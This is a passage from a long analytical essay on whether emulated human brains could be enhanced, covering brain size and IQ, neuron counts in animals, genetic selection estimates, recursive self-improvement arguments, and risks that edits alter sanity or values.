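| Lowest result in Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.10 | 15 |
| Nave and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.19 | 29 |
| Korologou-Linden and colleagues | 0.22 | 33 |
| Main result in Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.24 | 36 |
| *Brain Volume and Intelligence* | 0.40 | 60 |

None of these calculations is a forecast, because they all assume that size causes the whole difference and that the relation stays linear far outside the measured range. Almost everyone is within three standard deviations of the average, so extrapolating this far is a bit like using ordinary basketball players' records to predict how well someone three and a half metres tall would play.

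These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that intelligence rises in a straight line with brain volume. If it rises with the logarithm of volume instead, each doubling adds the same amount. Assuming both curves have the same slope at the average brain size, doubling the volume then adds 25 points rather than 36, and quadrupling it adds 50 rather than 108. For a brain 20 per cent larger than average, the two curves differ by less than one point, so it would be hard to tell from data on living people which is right.

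The relation between brain size and intelligence seems to flatten. Nave and colleagues found that it seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the smallest and largest brains. People with megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain is abnormally large, typically score below average on intelligence tests, according to the University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*. This shows that extra tissue isn't enough to raise intelligence, but it doesn't prove that size itself does harm, because the mutations that cause megalencephaly often disrupt how neurons grow and connect. Men have larger brains than women on average but not higher IQs, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for volume.

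The gain could also be larger than the original estimate. Intelligence may depend on the number of neurons, which brain volume measures only roughly. Suppose volume has a correlation of 0.6 with neuron number and affects intelligence in no other way. One standard deviation more neurons would then add 0.24 ÷ 0.6 = 0.4 standard deviations of intelligence. The gain from doubling the number of neurons depends on how much that number varies between people. If its standard deviation is 10 per cent of the average, doubling is an increase of 10 standard deviations and would add 60 IQ points. If it is 20 per cent, doubling is an increase of only 5 standard deviations and would add 30 points, which is less than the original estimate.

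An engineer could also put the new neurons where they would help most, whereas people with naturally large brains have extra neurons in nearly every region. But those people grew up with their extra neurons and had decades to learn with them, so we can't infer from the correlation how much an adult would gain from newly added ones.

### Counting neurons in other animals

Brain size varies far more between species than between people. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a quick way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup, staining the cell nuclei, and counting them in small samples. Her counts show that a brain's volume can be a very poor guide to its number of neurons. When rodent brains evolved to be larger, their neurons became larger too, so a rat-like brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh more than 30 kilograms. Primate neurons stayed small,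 so primates gained neurons almost in proportion to brain size. The human brain fits this pattern as a very large primate brain.

| Animal | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 6 billion | about 28 billion |
| Human | 16 billion | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion (neocortex, disputed) | not counted |

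An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the elephant may need them to control its trunk. Its cortex weighs about twice as much as a person's but has only a third as many neurons. The elephant is therefore evidence against the idea that brain size or total neuron number determines intelligence, but it fits Herculano-Houzel's view that the number of neurons in the cortex matters most.

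The pilot whale is harder to fit into that view. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, had about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice as many as a human's. They counted cells in thin slices of tissue instead of dissolving it, and Herculano-Houzel's scaling rules predict far fewer. If the estimate is right, having more cortical neurons than people isn't enough to produce language or mathematics. Whales might still be cleverer than people realise, since they have no hands for making tools and are hard to test. But a whale's cortex also has different layers and much more thinly spread cells, so its neurons may do less than human neurons, or do different things.

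Humans have two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and can do far more, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that we can learn little about size alone from this comparison. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough to make a human, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference must be in how the brain works. He also points out that a brain 25 per cent larger than average can't automatically make someone superintelligent, because some people already have one. On the British figures, about one person in 200 does.

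Yudkowsky also gives an argument in favour of size. If better-organised brains had needed fewer neurons for the same work, and extra thinking had been of little use, selection should have shrunk them to save energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so a better design must have made additional neurons more worthwhile. By the same reasoning, enlarging an emulation might help more after other improvements than before them. Yudkowsky doesn't quantify this and says he knows relatively little about the returns from size.

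### Experiments that added to a brain

In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that human cells could make mice learn faster. They injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the brain's supporting cells. Many became astrocytes, which affect how synapses work, and these grew much larger than a mouse's own. As adults, the mice had stronger long-term potentiation and did better at learning a maze, noticing that an object had moved, and remembering where they had received a shock. Mice that received glial cells from other mice did not improve, so the benefit came from some property of the human cells and not just from having more glia.

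The human cells added to the mouse's brain were astrocytes, not neurons. They seemed to help the mouse's existing synapses strengthen, somewhat as the extra NR2B did in Doogie mice. Copying the effect would require an emulation detailed enough to include what astrocytes do. Even then, the gain might not carry over to an emulated human brain, which would already have human astrocytes.

The gene ARHGAP11B is more relevant because it adds neurons. Only humans and their extinct close relatives have it. It makes certain cells in the growing brain divide more times before they turn into neurons. Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden added it to mouse embryos in 2015, and some developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice. In 2020 his group and colleagues in Japan added it to marmosets, a kind of small monkey. The marmoset fetuses had a larger and more folded neocortex with more neurons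 in its upper layers. The researchers ended the pregnancies early for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

Mice with the gene have grown to adulthood, however, and in 2021 the Dresden group reported that one strain kept its larger neocortex and additional neurons. These mice adjusted better than ordinary mice when a rule they had learned changed, and they were less anxious. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing enlargement. The result is encouraging, but the improvement was limited, and the gene could have changed behaviour in ways besides adding neurons. The mice also developed with their larger brains from the start.

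An experiment that Amar Sahay, René Hen and colleagues published in 2011 is a more useful comparison for an adult emulation. A mouse's hippocampus makes new neurons throughout life, but many of them soon die. The team switched off a gene that helps kill them, so adult mice ended up with more. The mice became better at telling apart two similar cages, one where they had received shocks and one that was safe, but they did no better than other mice on several ordinary tests of learning and memory. Extra neurons can improve an adult brain, at least in a region that normally receives them and on a task that suits them.

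Adding neurons can also erase memories. In 2014 Katherine Akers, Paul Frankland and colleagues showed that when adult mice made more new neurons after learning to fear a place, they were more likely to forget the fear. The new cells formed connections in the circuit that held the memory, which probably disrupted it. Enlarging an emulation's hippocampus might make it easier for the person to learn new things but erase some of their memories from the past year.

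Researchers can set the number of neurons in a model. Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith used this in a 2014 model of Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the missing picture in a grid. The model uses spiking neurons to compare neighbouring pictures, compute the rule that turns one into the next, and apply it to fill the gap. Rasmussen and Eliasmith built it partly to study why scores decline with age, so they could vary the neurons as well as the strategy.

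In this type of model, a large group of neurons represents each picture, and random errors partly cancel out within the group. If the noise is independent, the error falls with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving it takes four times as many neurons and quartering it takes sixteen times as many. Adding neurons can prevent mistakes caused by noise, but it can't help with a puzzle whose rule the model has no way to work out. If people's errors have similar causes, enlargement without new learning would make someone more reliable and bring them closer to their own best performance, but each addition would help less than the one before.

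### When one part outgrows the others

Another objection, from Yudkowsky, is that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. A bigger frontal cortex, for example, also sends stronger signals, which could drown out signals from elsewhere. This is a risk even though enlarging the frontal cortex further looks like an obvious improvement, given that human evolution enlarged it.

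His example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with it are often extremely friendly, even to strangers, and many speak fluently with a large vocabulary, but they find arithmetic and simple puzzles about shapes very difficult. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while their frontal lobes are nearly normal in size. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that this gives frontal signals more influence than they would normally have, which keeps drawing attention to people and words, so they get the most practice with those. If Deacon is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions can alter someone's personality as well as their abilities.

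Yudkowsky adds that success with one change doesn't make the next one safe. Each change takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved for and could use up some of its ability to cope. Those conditions may be narrow, since a fairly subtle chemical imbalance seems able to cause psychosis. Enlargement could also shift someone's goals too slowly for them to notice. He thinks the problem may be solvable, because someone who understood the brain well enough could enlarge a region and adjust everything that depended on it at the same time.

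Williams syndrome is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the missing piece contains more than 20 genes, and several of them affect how neurons develop and work. The unusual balance of sizes may therefore not be the main cause. An engineer could also avoid changing the balance by enlarging every region in proportion, or by copying neurons and halving their signals. With the copying method, a frontal cortex with twice as many neurons would at first have exactly as much influence as before. That influence could grow as the copies learned to do different things, so an operator would have to keep measuring it.

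The main reply to Yudkowsky is that brains can adapt to change. A child's brain more than triples in size between birth and adulthood, and the child can think throughout. But most of that growth comes from larger cells, new connections, glia and insulation around the axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output), with little from new neurons, and it follows a programme that evolution has tested many times. It shows that a mind can survive gradual growth, but not that it can survive every kind.

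Adult brains can adapt as well. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues took adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth and gave their eyes the gene for the missing pigment. About twenty weeks later the monkeys could distinguish colours they had always confused, although their brains had never received such signals. In 2016 a team in Munich put neurons from mouse embryos into the visual cortex of adult mice whose own cells there had died. Within about two months the new neurons had connections from the right parts of the brain and responded to lines and movement much as the lost cells would have.

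Both experiments gave the brain something it had a use for. The transplanted neurons replaced missing ones, and the monkeys' visual systems could already compare signals from different cells in the eye. Nobody has shown that adding a large number of surplus neurons to a healthy adult cortex makes an animal more capable. Adults are also less adaptable than children in many ways, which is why people who start a second language at 40 usually keep an accent. An engineer might be able to restore a childlike level of plasticity to an emulation, but that could make existing memories and skills easier to overwrite.

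Adding one per cent a month seems much safer than doubling the brain overnight. At that rate, doubling would take

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 70 months

or nearly six years of the person's own time. The operator could test the person after each step, while the new neurons learned from the ones around them. This would probably deal with problems of adjustment. It wouldn't help if the larger brain had no stable way to work, because the operator would only reach the same failure more slowly.

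### Wiring, delay and what size can't change

The science writer Douglas Fox argued in *Scientific American* in 2011 that living brains may be close to a physical limit on intelligence. Adding neurons puts regions further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. Adding connections takes up space in the skull. Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more room and use more energy. Smaller neurons would save space, but ion channels sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon a single random opening can set off a false signal.

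Doubling a living brain's volume makes it about 26 per cent wider, so signals travelling at the same speed take about 26 per cent longer to cross it. The wiring also grows faster than the number of neurons. Across mammals, the volume of white matter (the long-distance wiring) is roughly proportional to the volume of grey matter raised to the power of 1.23, so a brain with twice as much grey matter tends to have about 2.3 times as much white matter.

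Software removes most of these limits. An axon in an emulation takes up no space, and an engineer can choose its delay. A new neuron could send a signal to the other side of the brain as quickly as to its neighbours. The engineer could also leave out the random opening of ion channels. But it might be better to keep the existing delays, because the person's brain has learned with them. Whether a synapse strengthens often depends on which of two neurons fired first, and changing the delays could change that order.

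The number of connections would still limit an emulated brain's size. If every neuron stayed connected to the same proportion of the others, ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many connections, and the computer would have to process them all. Living brains avoid this by connecting most neurons only to others nearby, and a very large emulation would probably have to do the same. Its distant parts would then share less information, and at some size it might work more like a group of closely cooperating minds than a single mind.

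It would be hard to make an emulated mind both enormous and extremely fast, because signal delay becomes a limit again when the emulation speeds up. Suppose a signal between two regions normally takes 10 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in that time, so at normal speed the computers running the two regions could be in different countries. At a thousand times normal speed they would have to be within 2 kilometres of each other, and at a million times within 2 metres, even if the chips caused no delay.

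In a 2025 essay, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram considers what a bigger brain could think about. People have enough neurons for a language in which they can combine tens of thousands of words, and cats apparently don't. Wolfram suggests that much larger brains might have many more concepts, and perhaps a way of combining them that we can't follow any more than a cat can follow a sentence. If there is a similar threshold above us, correlations between IQ and brain size in living people wouldn't reveal it. But Wolfram doesn't say how many neurons a brain would need to cross it, and the pilot whale is a reason to doubt that it depends only on the number of neurons.

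He also describes a limit that applies to brains of any size. Some processes are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. Other processes have shortcuts, which is why astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every day in between. A larger mind might find more of these shortcuts than people have, but nobody knows how many are left to find.

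## How far beyond drugs enhancement could go

A stimulant improves a given ability in healthy people by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, while a few people score 4 standard deviations above average without drugs. A person's ability can therefore exceed the average by at least twenty times the improvement from a stimulant. This doesn't require a much larger brain. Given the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, we'd expect someone that far above average to have a brain only about 10 per cent larger than usual. It is much less clear whether anyone could improve an existing brain that much, or take one beyond the best that has ever lived.

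### The best existing minds

*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) describes a study by the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 eminent scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, for a book published in 1952. Their median scores in both mathematics and language were about 4 standard deviations above average. The figure is less exact than it looks, because a test-maker would have to examine more than 300,000 people from the general population to find even ten who score that high.

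Differences near the top of the scale also seem to matter outside tests. Another study followed people who had scored in about the top 1 per cent at age 13. Those with the highest scores were more likely to earn a doctorate, a patent or a permanent university post than those who had only just qualified. Hsu concludes that high ability is necessary but not sufficient for success in science, so an emulation enhanced to Pauling's level wouldn't necessarily achieve what Pauling did.

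Further up the scale, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Hsu suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been 6 standard deviations above average, or about one in a billion, but this is a guess. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew Einstein well, said that nobody else he had met had a mind as quick as von Neumann's. A colleague, Herman Goldstine, once asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and he recited it from memory until Goldstine stopped him after ten or fifteen minutes. These stories are good evidence that von Neumann was extraordinary, but they can't be converted into a number of standard deviations.

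A company could scan someone like Pauling instead of enhancing an emulation of an average volunteer. The first emulations might therefore start near the top of the human range, where there is the least evidence that further improvement is possible. Removing an ordinary weakness might not help an emulation of someone who never had it.

### Adding up favourable genes

The largest estimates come from genetics. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, considered parents who create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of its group. If the predictable differences between the embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, the gain is

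1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the article, gives both figures and says they come from a simulation of 10 million couples. The result assumes that a genetic test captures all of those differences. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses only common variants, which explain about a third of the variation in test scores, and puts the upper limit at 9 points. Each additional embryo adds less. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure, the best of a hundred embryos would gain 18.8 points, only about 7 more than the best of ten.

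Repeating the process could achieve more. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and select again. A generation might take six months or less. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates that ten generations would add fewer than 130 IQ points, because useful variation gradually runs out. The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from stem cells.

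Hsu gets a far larger number by imagining a person with every favourable variant. In his model, N variants each add the same small amount to intelligence, and the number that people have varies with a standard deviation of about √N. The most that anyone could gain is then

N ÷ √N = √N standard deviations

He estimates that N is about 10,000, which gives 100 standard deviations. In a 2015 article for Nautilus, he describes this as an IQ of over 1,000 and says "we can't imagine" what it would mean.

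The formula is too generous, because it counts all 10,000 variants as gains when most people already have most of them. Elsewhere in the same notes, Hsu gives an example in which the average person has 9,000 favourable variants and lacks 1,000. Someone 3 standard deviations above average lacks 900, so one standard deviation is about 33 variants. The most that an average person could gain is therefore

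1,000 ÷ 33 ≈ 30 standard deviations

That is still enormous, but less than a third of the figure he published. The value of N is also very uncertain. Hsu's team was looking for a difference of about 40 variants between people whose scores were one standard deviation apart. Even after averaging over several thousand people, the random error was larger than that, at about 50 to 100 variants.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the variants' effects keep adding up. Within the normal range they mostly seem to, since relatives' scores are similar roughly in proportion to the genes they share. But in Hsu's example nearly everyone lacks between 900 and 1,100 favourable variants, and we can't learn much from them about a person who has them all. His data gave about the same number of variants for height. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so by the same reasoning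 a man with every variant for tallness would be nearly 4 metres tall, or nearly 9 metres using the original formula. His skeleton would fail long before that, because a man five times the usual height would weigh about 125 times as much, but his bones would have only 25 times the cross-section.

Hsu replies with examples from breeding. After more than a hundred generations of selection, the maize strains with the most and least oil differ by 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection is still working. Farm hens lay almost an egg a day, while their wild ancestors laid about one a month. But breeders can't repeat that thirtyfold increase, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg.

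IQ only ranks people against one another, so it stops being informative well before 30 standard deviations. In Hsu's model, each standard deviation still corresponds to about 33 genetic variants, but nobody knows what mental ability the extra variants would bring.

### What carries over to an adult brain

These genetic gains may not carry over to an emulation, because it copies a brain that has already grown. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, similarly expects large improvements to developed adult brains to be difficult. However, he was discussing brain–computer interfaces, and he thinks emulation would be far more powerful than those.

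*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, published online in 2024, compares the options. Its author wants to create many people 7 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and dismisses drugs, sleep and brain training as too weak to consider. He suggests that editing genes in an adult's brain cells could add 2 or 3 standard deviations at most, because many of the genes are no longer active, the best periods for learning have passed, and the edits wouldn't reach every cell. Software could reach every cell in an emulation, but the other two problems would remain.

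The author prefers choosing genes before birth. Existing genetic scores explain about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is roughly a third. Raising an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations would therefore raise its expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, which is half his target. He acknowledges that his comparison has little support, and calls its summary a "table of made-up numbers".

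The table puts these estimates on one scale, together with the earlier calculations for bigger brains and for twenty small edits.

| Source of the difference | Standard deviations | IQ points | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose of a stimulant, for a single ability | 0.1 to 0.2 | Not shown to raise IQ | Measured |
| Best of ten embryos | 0.6 to 0.8 | 9 to 11.5 | Extrapolated from measured variation |
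| Doubling brain volume | 1 to 4 | 15 to 60 | Extrapolated |
| Editing genes in an adult brain | 2 to 3 at most | 30 to 45 | Guessed |
| Choosing genes before birth, with existing scores | 3.3 | 50 | Extrapolated |
| Twenty edits that add up perfectly | 4 | 60 | Guessed |
| Eminent scientists | About 4 | About 60 | Measured, with a rough conversion |
| Von Neumann | 6 | 90 | Guessed |
| Ten generations of embryo selection | Under 8.7 | Under 130 | Extrapolated |
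| Every favourable variant | 30 to 100 | 450 to 1,500 | Extrapolated very far |

Only the rows for stimulants and eminent scientists are measurements, and the scientists' scores measure differences between people, not improvements made to a brain. To achieve the genetic gains in software, engineers would have to grow a simulated brain from different genes, which would create a new person rather than an improved copy of an existing one.

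### What speed and copies add

*Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways for a mind to surpass people. Speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence comes from many minds working together. Quality superintelligence means better thinking, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees. Emulations could achieve the first two without modification, but quality superintelligence would require changing the mind itself. Bostrom adds that any of the three could eventually invent the technology to produce the others.

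An emulated mathematician running at a thousand times normal speed could do 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, in one day. In that time she could learn a language or write a textbook. If the 2026 memo's estimate for one emulation at normal speed is scaled up a thousandfold, running her would take about 20 million H100 chips, half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026, and would cost about $960 million a day.

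The extra time wouldn't help her with a thought that her mind can't hold. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made this point in 1993 when he asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. A little arithmetic shows the difference between a hard problem and an impossible one. If she has a chance q of solving a problem on any given day, her chance of solving it within n days is

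1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1 per cent, she has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem in 1,000 days. A thousand copies working for one day would have the same chance if their attempts were independent. In practice they would do worse, because they start with the same memories and would often make the same mistakes. If q is zero, more days or copies won't help, and she would need a change that raised q. Even a tiny increase could help a lot, because her mind runs so fast.

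### Could a human mind understand anything, given time?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. In his view, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers. The idea comes from computer science. With enough time and memory, a home computer from 1985 could run any program that a modern one can, and Deutsch thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. If he is right, quality superintelligence isn't a separate category from greater speed and memory.

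Speed can make up for some mental limits. Combined with written notes, for example, it can substitute for a better working memory. Suppose a machine works only if an engineer finds the right six parts out of 40. A mind that could consider all 40 together might see the answer immediately. An ordinary engineer could write the parts down and check all 3.8 million sets of six. At a minute each, this would take 7.3 years without a break, but an emulation of the engineer running at a thousand times normal speed would finish in less than three days.

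But if the machine needs the right 12 parts out of 80, checking every set would take more than 100,000 years even at that speed. Deutsch could accept this, since his claim is about what people can understand in principle. In practice, though, a changed mind might find in an afternoon an answer that it would never have reached unchanged. The method also assumes that the engineer can recognise the right set.

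Deutsch's claim seems very hard to test, because he can blame any failure to understand something on too little time, knowledge or interest. People given unlimited time on Raven's matrices still get very different scores, which counts somewhat against him, although the low scorers might lack a method that someone could teach them. Wolfram's suggestion that larger brains could have concepts beyond our reach is no easier to test. People deciding whether to enhance an emulation need to know whether the change would save more time than running the original mind faster. They can't learn this from Deutsch's argument, and they don't need to settle whether he is right before they decide.

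### Would one improvement lead to the next?

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that only some methods of creating minds are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent minds. Writing an intelligent program would probably count, since programmers can nearly always improve a program. Having children doesn't count, because getting better at it wouldn't make the children geniuses. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate emulation is only more like the original person, and even a perfect copy would be no more intelligent than that person.

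Chalmers still thinks emulation could help to create greater intelligence. Fast copies might discover an extendible method, or researchers might learn enough from emulations to modify them. He sees little reason to think that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence, but he takes the possibility of diminishing returns more seriously. If the first improvement adds 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

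Yudkowsky frames the same question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. Below 1 the reaction dies away, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. For enhancement, let g be the first gain and let each gain make possible another that is k times as large. If k is less than 1, the total is

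g ÷ (1 − k)

A first gain of half a standard deviation would lead to a total gain of 1 standard deviation if k were 0.5, and 5 if k were 0.9. If k were 1 or more, the gains would continue until something else stopped them.

In Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" scenario, k is below 1 because useful discoveries become exponentially harder to find, so a million von Neumanns might achieve only six times as much as ten. In his "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is well above 1. The argument for this is that human ancestors didn't need ever longer periods of evolution for each major advance in intelligence. Earlier inventions, such as farming and computers, also didn't let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas software could make equivalent changes to itself. Yudkowsky was writing mainly about artificial intelligence, and he says that nobody understands minds well enough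 to calculate k.

Hanson expects improvement to be slower and to involve many more people. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of their 2008 exchange, he gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and showed the public an early form of hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted his researchers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. They were years ahead of everyone else, but the tools didn't make them dramatically more productive, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks the gains were limited because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This is consistent with his view that only a limited set of tweaks to emulations will be found.

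Engelbart's tools didn't change his team's brains, so his story is weaker evidence about people who could edit their own. However, Hanson's explanation fits the experiments on mouse memory, which have produced many separate improvements but no general theory of what to change next. A slightly cleverer neuroscientist would still need thousands of results like these.

How fast she could get them may matter more than how clever she is. At a thousand times normal speed, a six-month trial of an edited copy would take only about four and a half hours. Emulations could therefore study their own brains much faster than they could study crops or medicines, provided they could pay for the computing. This is the best reason to think that k might be higher for emulations than it was for Engelbart's team. But the emulation would have to be accurate over months of its own time, and according to the 2024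 overview, neuroscientists know little about processes in neurons that last longer than about five seconds. If the model got those processes wrong, the trials would give misleading answers.

### Slow experiments and expensive minds

Most other research has to wait for the world. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent growing a crop. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in

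1 + 9 ÷ 1,000 = 1.009 years

The project goes only 9.9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast mind couldn't do it in less than a year. The same limit applies to copies if only nine tenths of the work can be divided between them. Better thinking could help in a way that speed doesn't. A cleverer scientist couldn't make the crop grow faster, but she might answer the question with one experiment instead of three.

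Cost would also favour leaving many emulations unmodified. Running a mind with twice as many neurons might cost as much as running four ordinary copies, which would be better for answering letters or checking contracts. The larger mind would be worth the money only for problems it handled better than four copies working together, and nobody knows how common those are. An edit that improved a mind without making it more expensive to run would be much better value.

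### Testing a mind that outgrows its testers

Operators could compare an edited mind with the original as long as the tests were hard enough. An ordinary IQ test would soon become useless, because a perfect score wouldn't show whether a mind was slightly or vastly better than the test requires. People would also struggle to write harder questions if they had to know the answers first.

Some problems avoid this difficulty because they are much easier to check than to solve. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers to confirm a factorisation that would have taken years to find. Software can check each step of a formal mathematical proof, even a proof that no person could have found. Operators could also rank successive versions without a human opponent by having them play each other at chess or other strategy games. These methods would work well for mathematics, programming and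 games.

They would be much less useful for history, politics or choosing which research to fund, where there is no quick way to check an answer. If an enhanced mind recommended a policy its testers thought foolish, they couldn't easily tell whether it had made a mistake or had seen something they had missed.

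## Risks to sanity, values and identity

An enhanced mind that gives strange advice may have seen something its testers missed, or it may be ill. Even if it stays sane, it might come to want different things, or change so much that the person who agreed to the first edit no longer exists. Its test scores could keep rising through any of these changes.

### Illness that the patient doesn't notice

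Yudkowsky expects that people who tried to raise their own intelligence by trial and error would have to become clever enough to modify themselves safely before the accumulated changes made their brains too fragile to take any more. He worries more about kinds of insanity that take a while to appear than about a sudden breakdown, after which a backup could replace the broken mind. A test copy could seem well throughout its trial, and the operator would then make the same edit to the original.

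Roughly half of people with schizophrenia don't believe they are ill, and this lack of insight seems to be part of the illness. Schizophrenia can also develop slowly, with vague signs such as low mood and poor concentration appearing long before clearly psychotic symptoms. If an edit caused an illness that took five years to appear, a six-month trial would miss it. A faster computer could run those five years in less time, but this would help only if the emulation stayed accurate throughout.

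Rare illnesses also require many copies. Suppose an operator tests an edit on 35 copies and none of them becomes ill. The true risk could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8 per cent

because at that risk all 35 would stay well one time in 20. Ruling out a risk above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 healthy copies. The operator could also look for trouble inside the emulation, but no brain scan can yet diagnose schizophrenia in an individual, so nobody would know exactly what to look for.

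Only about 3 people in 100 ever have a psychotic disorder, even though most go through fevers, grief and sleepless nights, and only a few of those who take amphetamine become psychotic. Yudkowsky takes psychosis as a sign that brains tolerate little change, but these figures suggest that ordinary brains have a reasonable margin of safety against ordinary disturbances. We don't know how large the margin would be against changes that no brain has ever undergone.

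### Treatments that change what people want

Doctors have already seen a treatment change people's desires without making them psychotic. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, which makes movement slow and difficult. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. In effect, these drugs change a parameter of a few types of receptor. They help patients move, but some patients start to gamble or shop compulsively.

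The DOMINION study, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, measured how often this happens. The researchers interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada about four such behaviours, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. About 17 per cent of patients on a dopamine agonist had at least one of them, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The medical news site MDedge reported these figures from a conference:

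| Behaviour | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Problem gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, about one patient in ten had a disorder because of them. The study couldn't prove this, since it interviewed each patient only once and nobody assigned the drugs at random. (It also had support from a manufacturer, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*.)

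Other studies make a causal link more likely. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent against 6.9 per cent. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those taking the drugs. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, reports that the risk rose with the dose. Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation, because Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found more of these symptoms in people who took dopamine agonists for hormonal conditions.

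Some surveys give far higher figures. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 per cent of European patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but the survey counted spending too much time on hobbies. Symptom questionnaires pick up more people than interviews designed to diagnose a disorder.

A drug can make a patient gamble compulsively without changing his values. He may gamble every night and hate it, because the drug has given him an urge he doesn't want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the desires a person has from the desires he wants to have. An operator could help a reluctant gambler fairly easily, because he would ask for help, but someone who had come to believe that gambling was the best way to spend a life wouldn't complain.

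Deep brain stimulation raises similar concerns. Surgeons implant electrodes, often in a small brain region called the subthalamic nucleus, and a device sends pulses through them that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Suppose the pulses make a patient manic. He runs up large debts, and medicine for the mania doesn't work. With the device off, he thinks clearly but is too disabled to get out of bed. His doctors ask him to choose while it is off, and he chooses to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

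Researchers disagree about how common changes of mood and personality are after this surgery, partly because they look for them in different ways. A study that mainly measures movement could easily miss a change of character. Long interviews with patients could pick up an effect of recovery itself, since a person who suddenly gets better after years of illness might feel unfamiliar to themselves.

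A patient's own account has another weakness, because a change in his mind can also alter how he judges himself. He might feel normal while his family finds him reckless or irritable. His family could be wrong, but an operator who asked only the enhanced mind might miss changes that its friends could see.

Not every change of values is a fault. Someone who becomes better at following arguments might leave a religion or stop eating meat, and she could be right to do so. One way to distinguish such a change from damage is to test whether she can persuade her unmodified self. That test would work better for opinions than for affections, because affections such as love for one's children rarely result from argument.

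### One mind changed in a hundred steps

Suppose Ruth, an emulated mind, accepts a hundred small edits over ten years. Each one leaves her with 99 per cent of whatever matters for her survival, such as her memories, her character and the people she loves. If the losses compound, she ends up with

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

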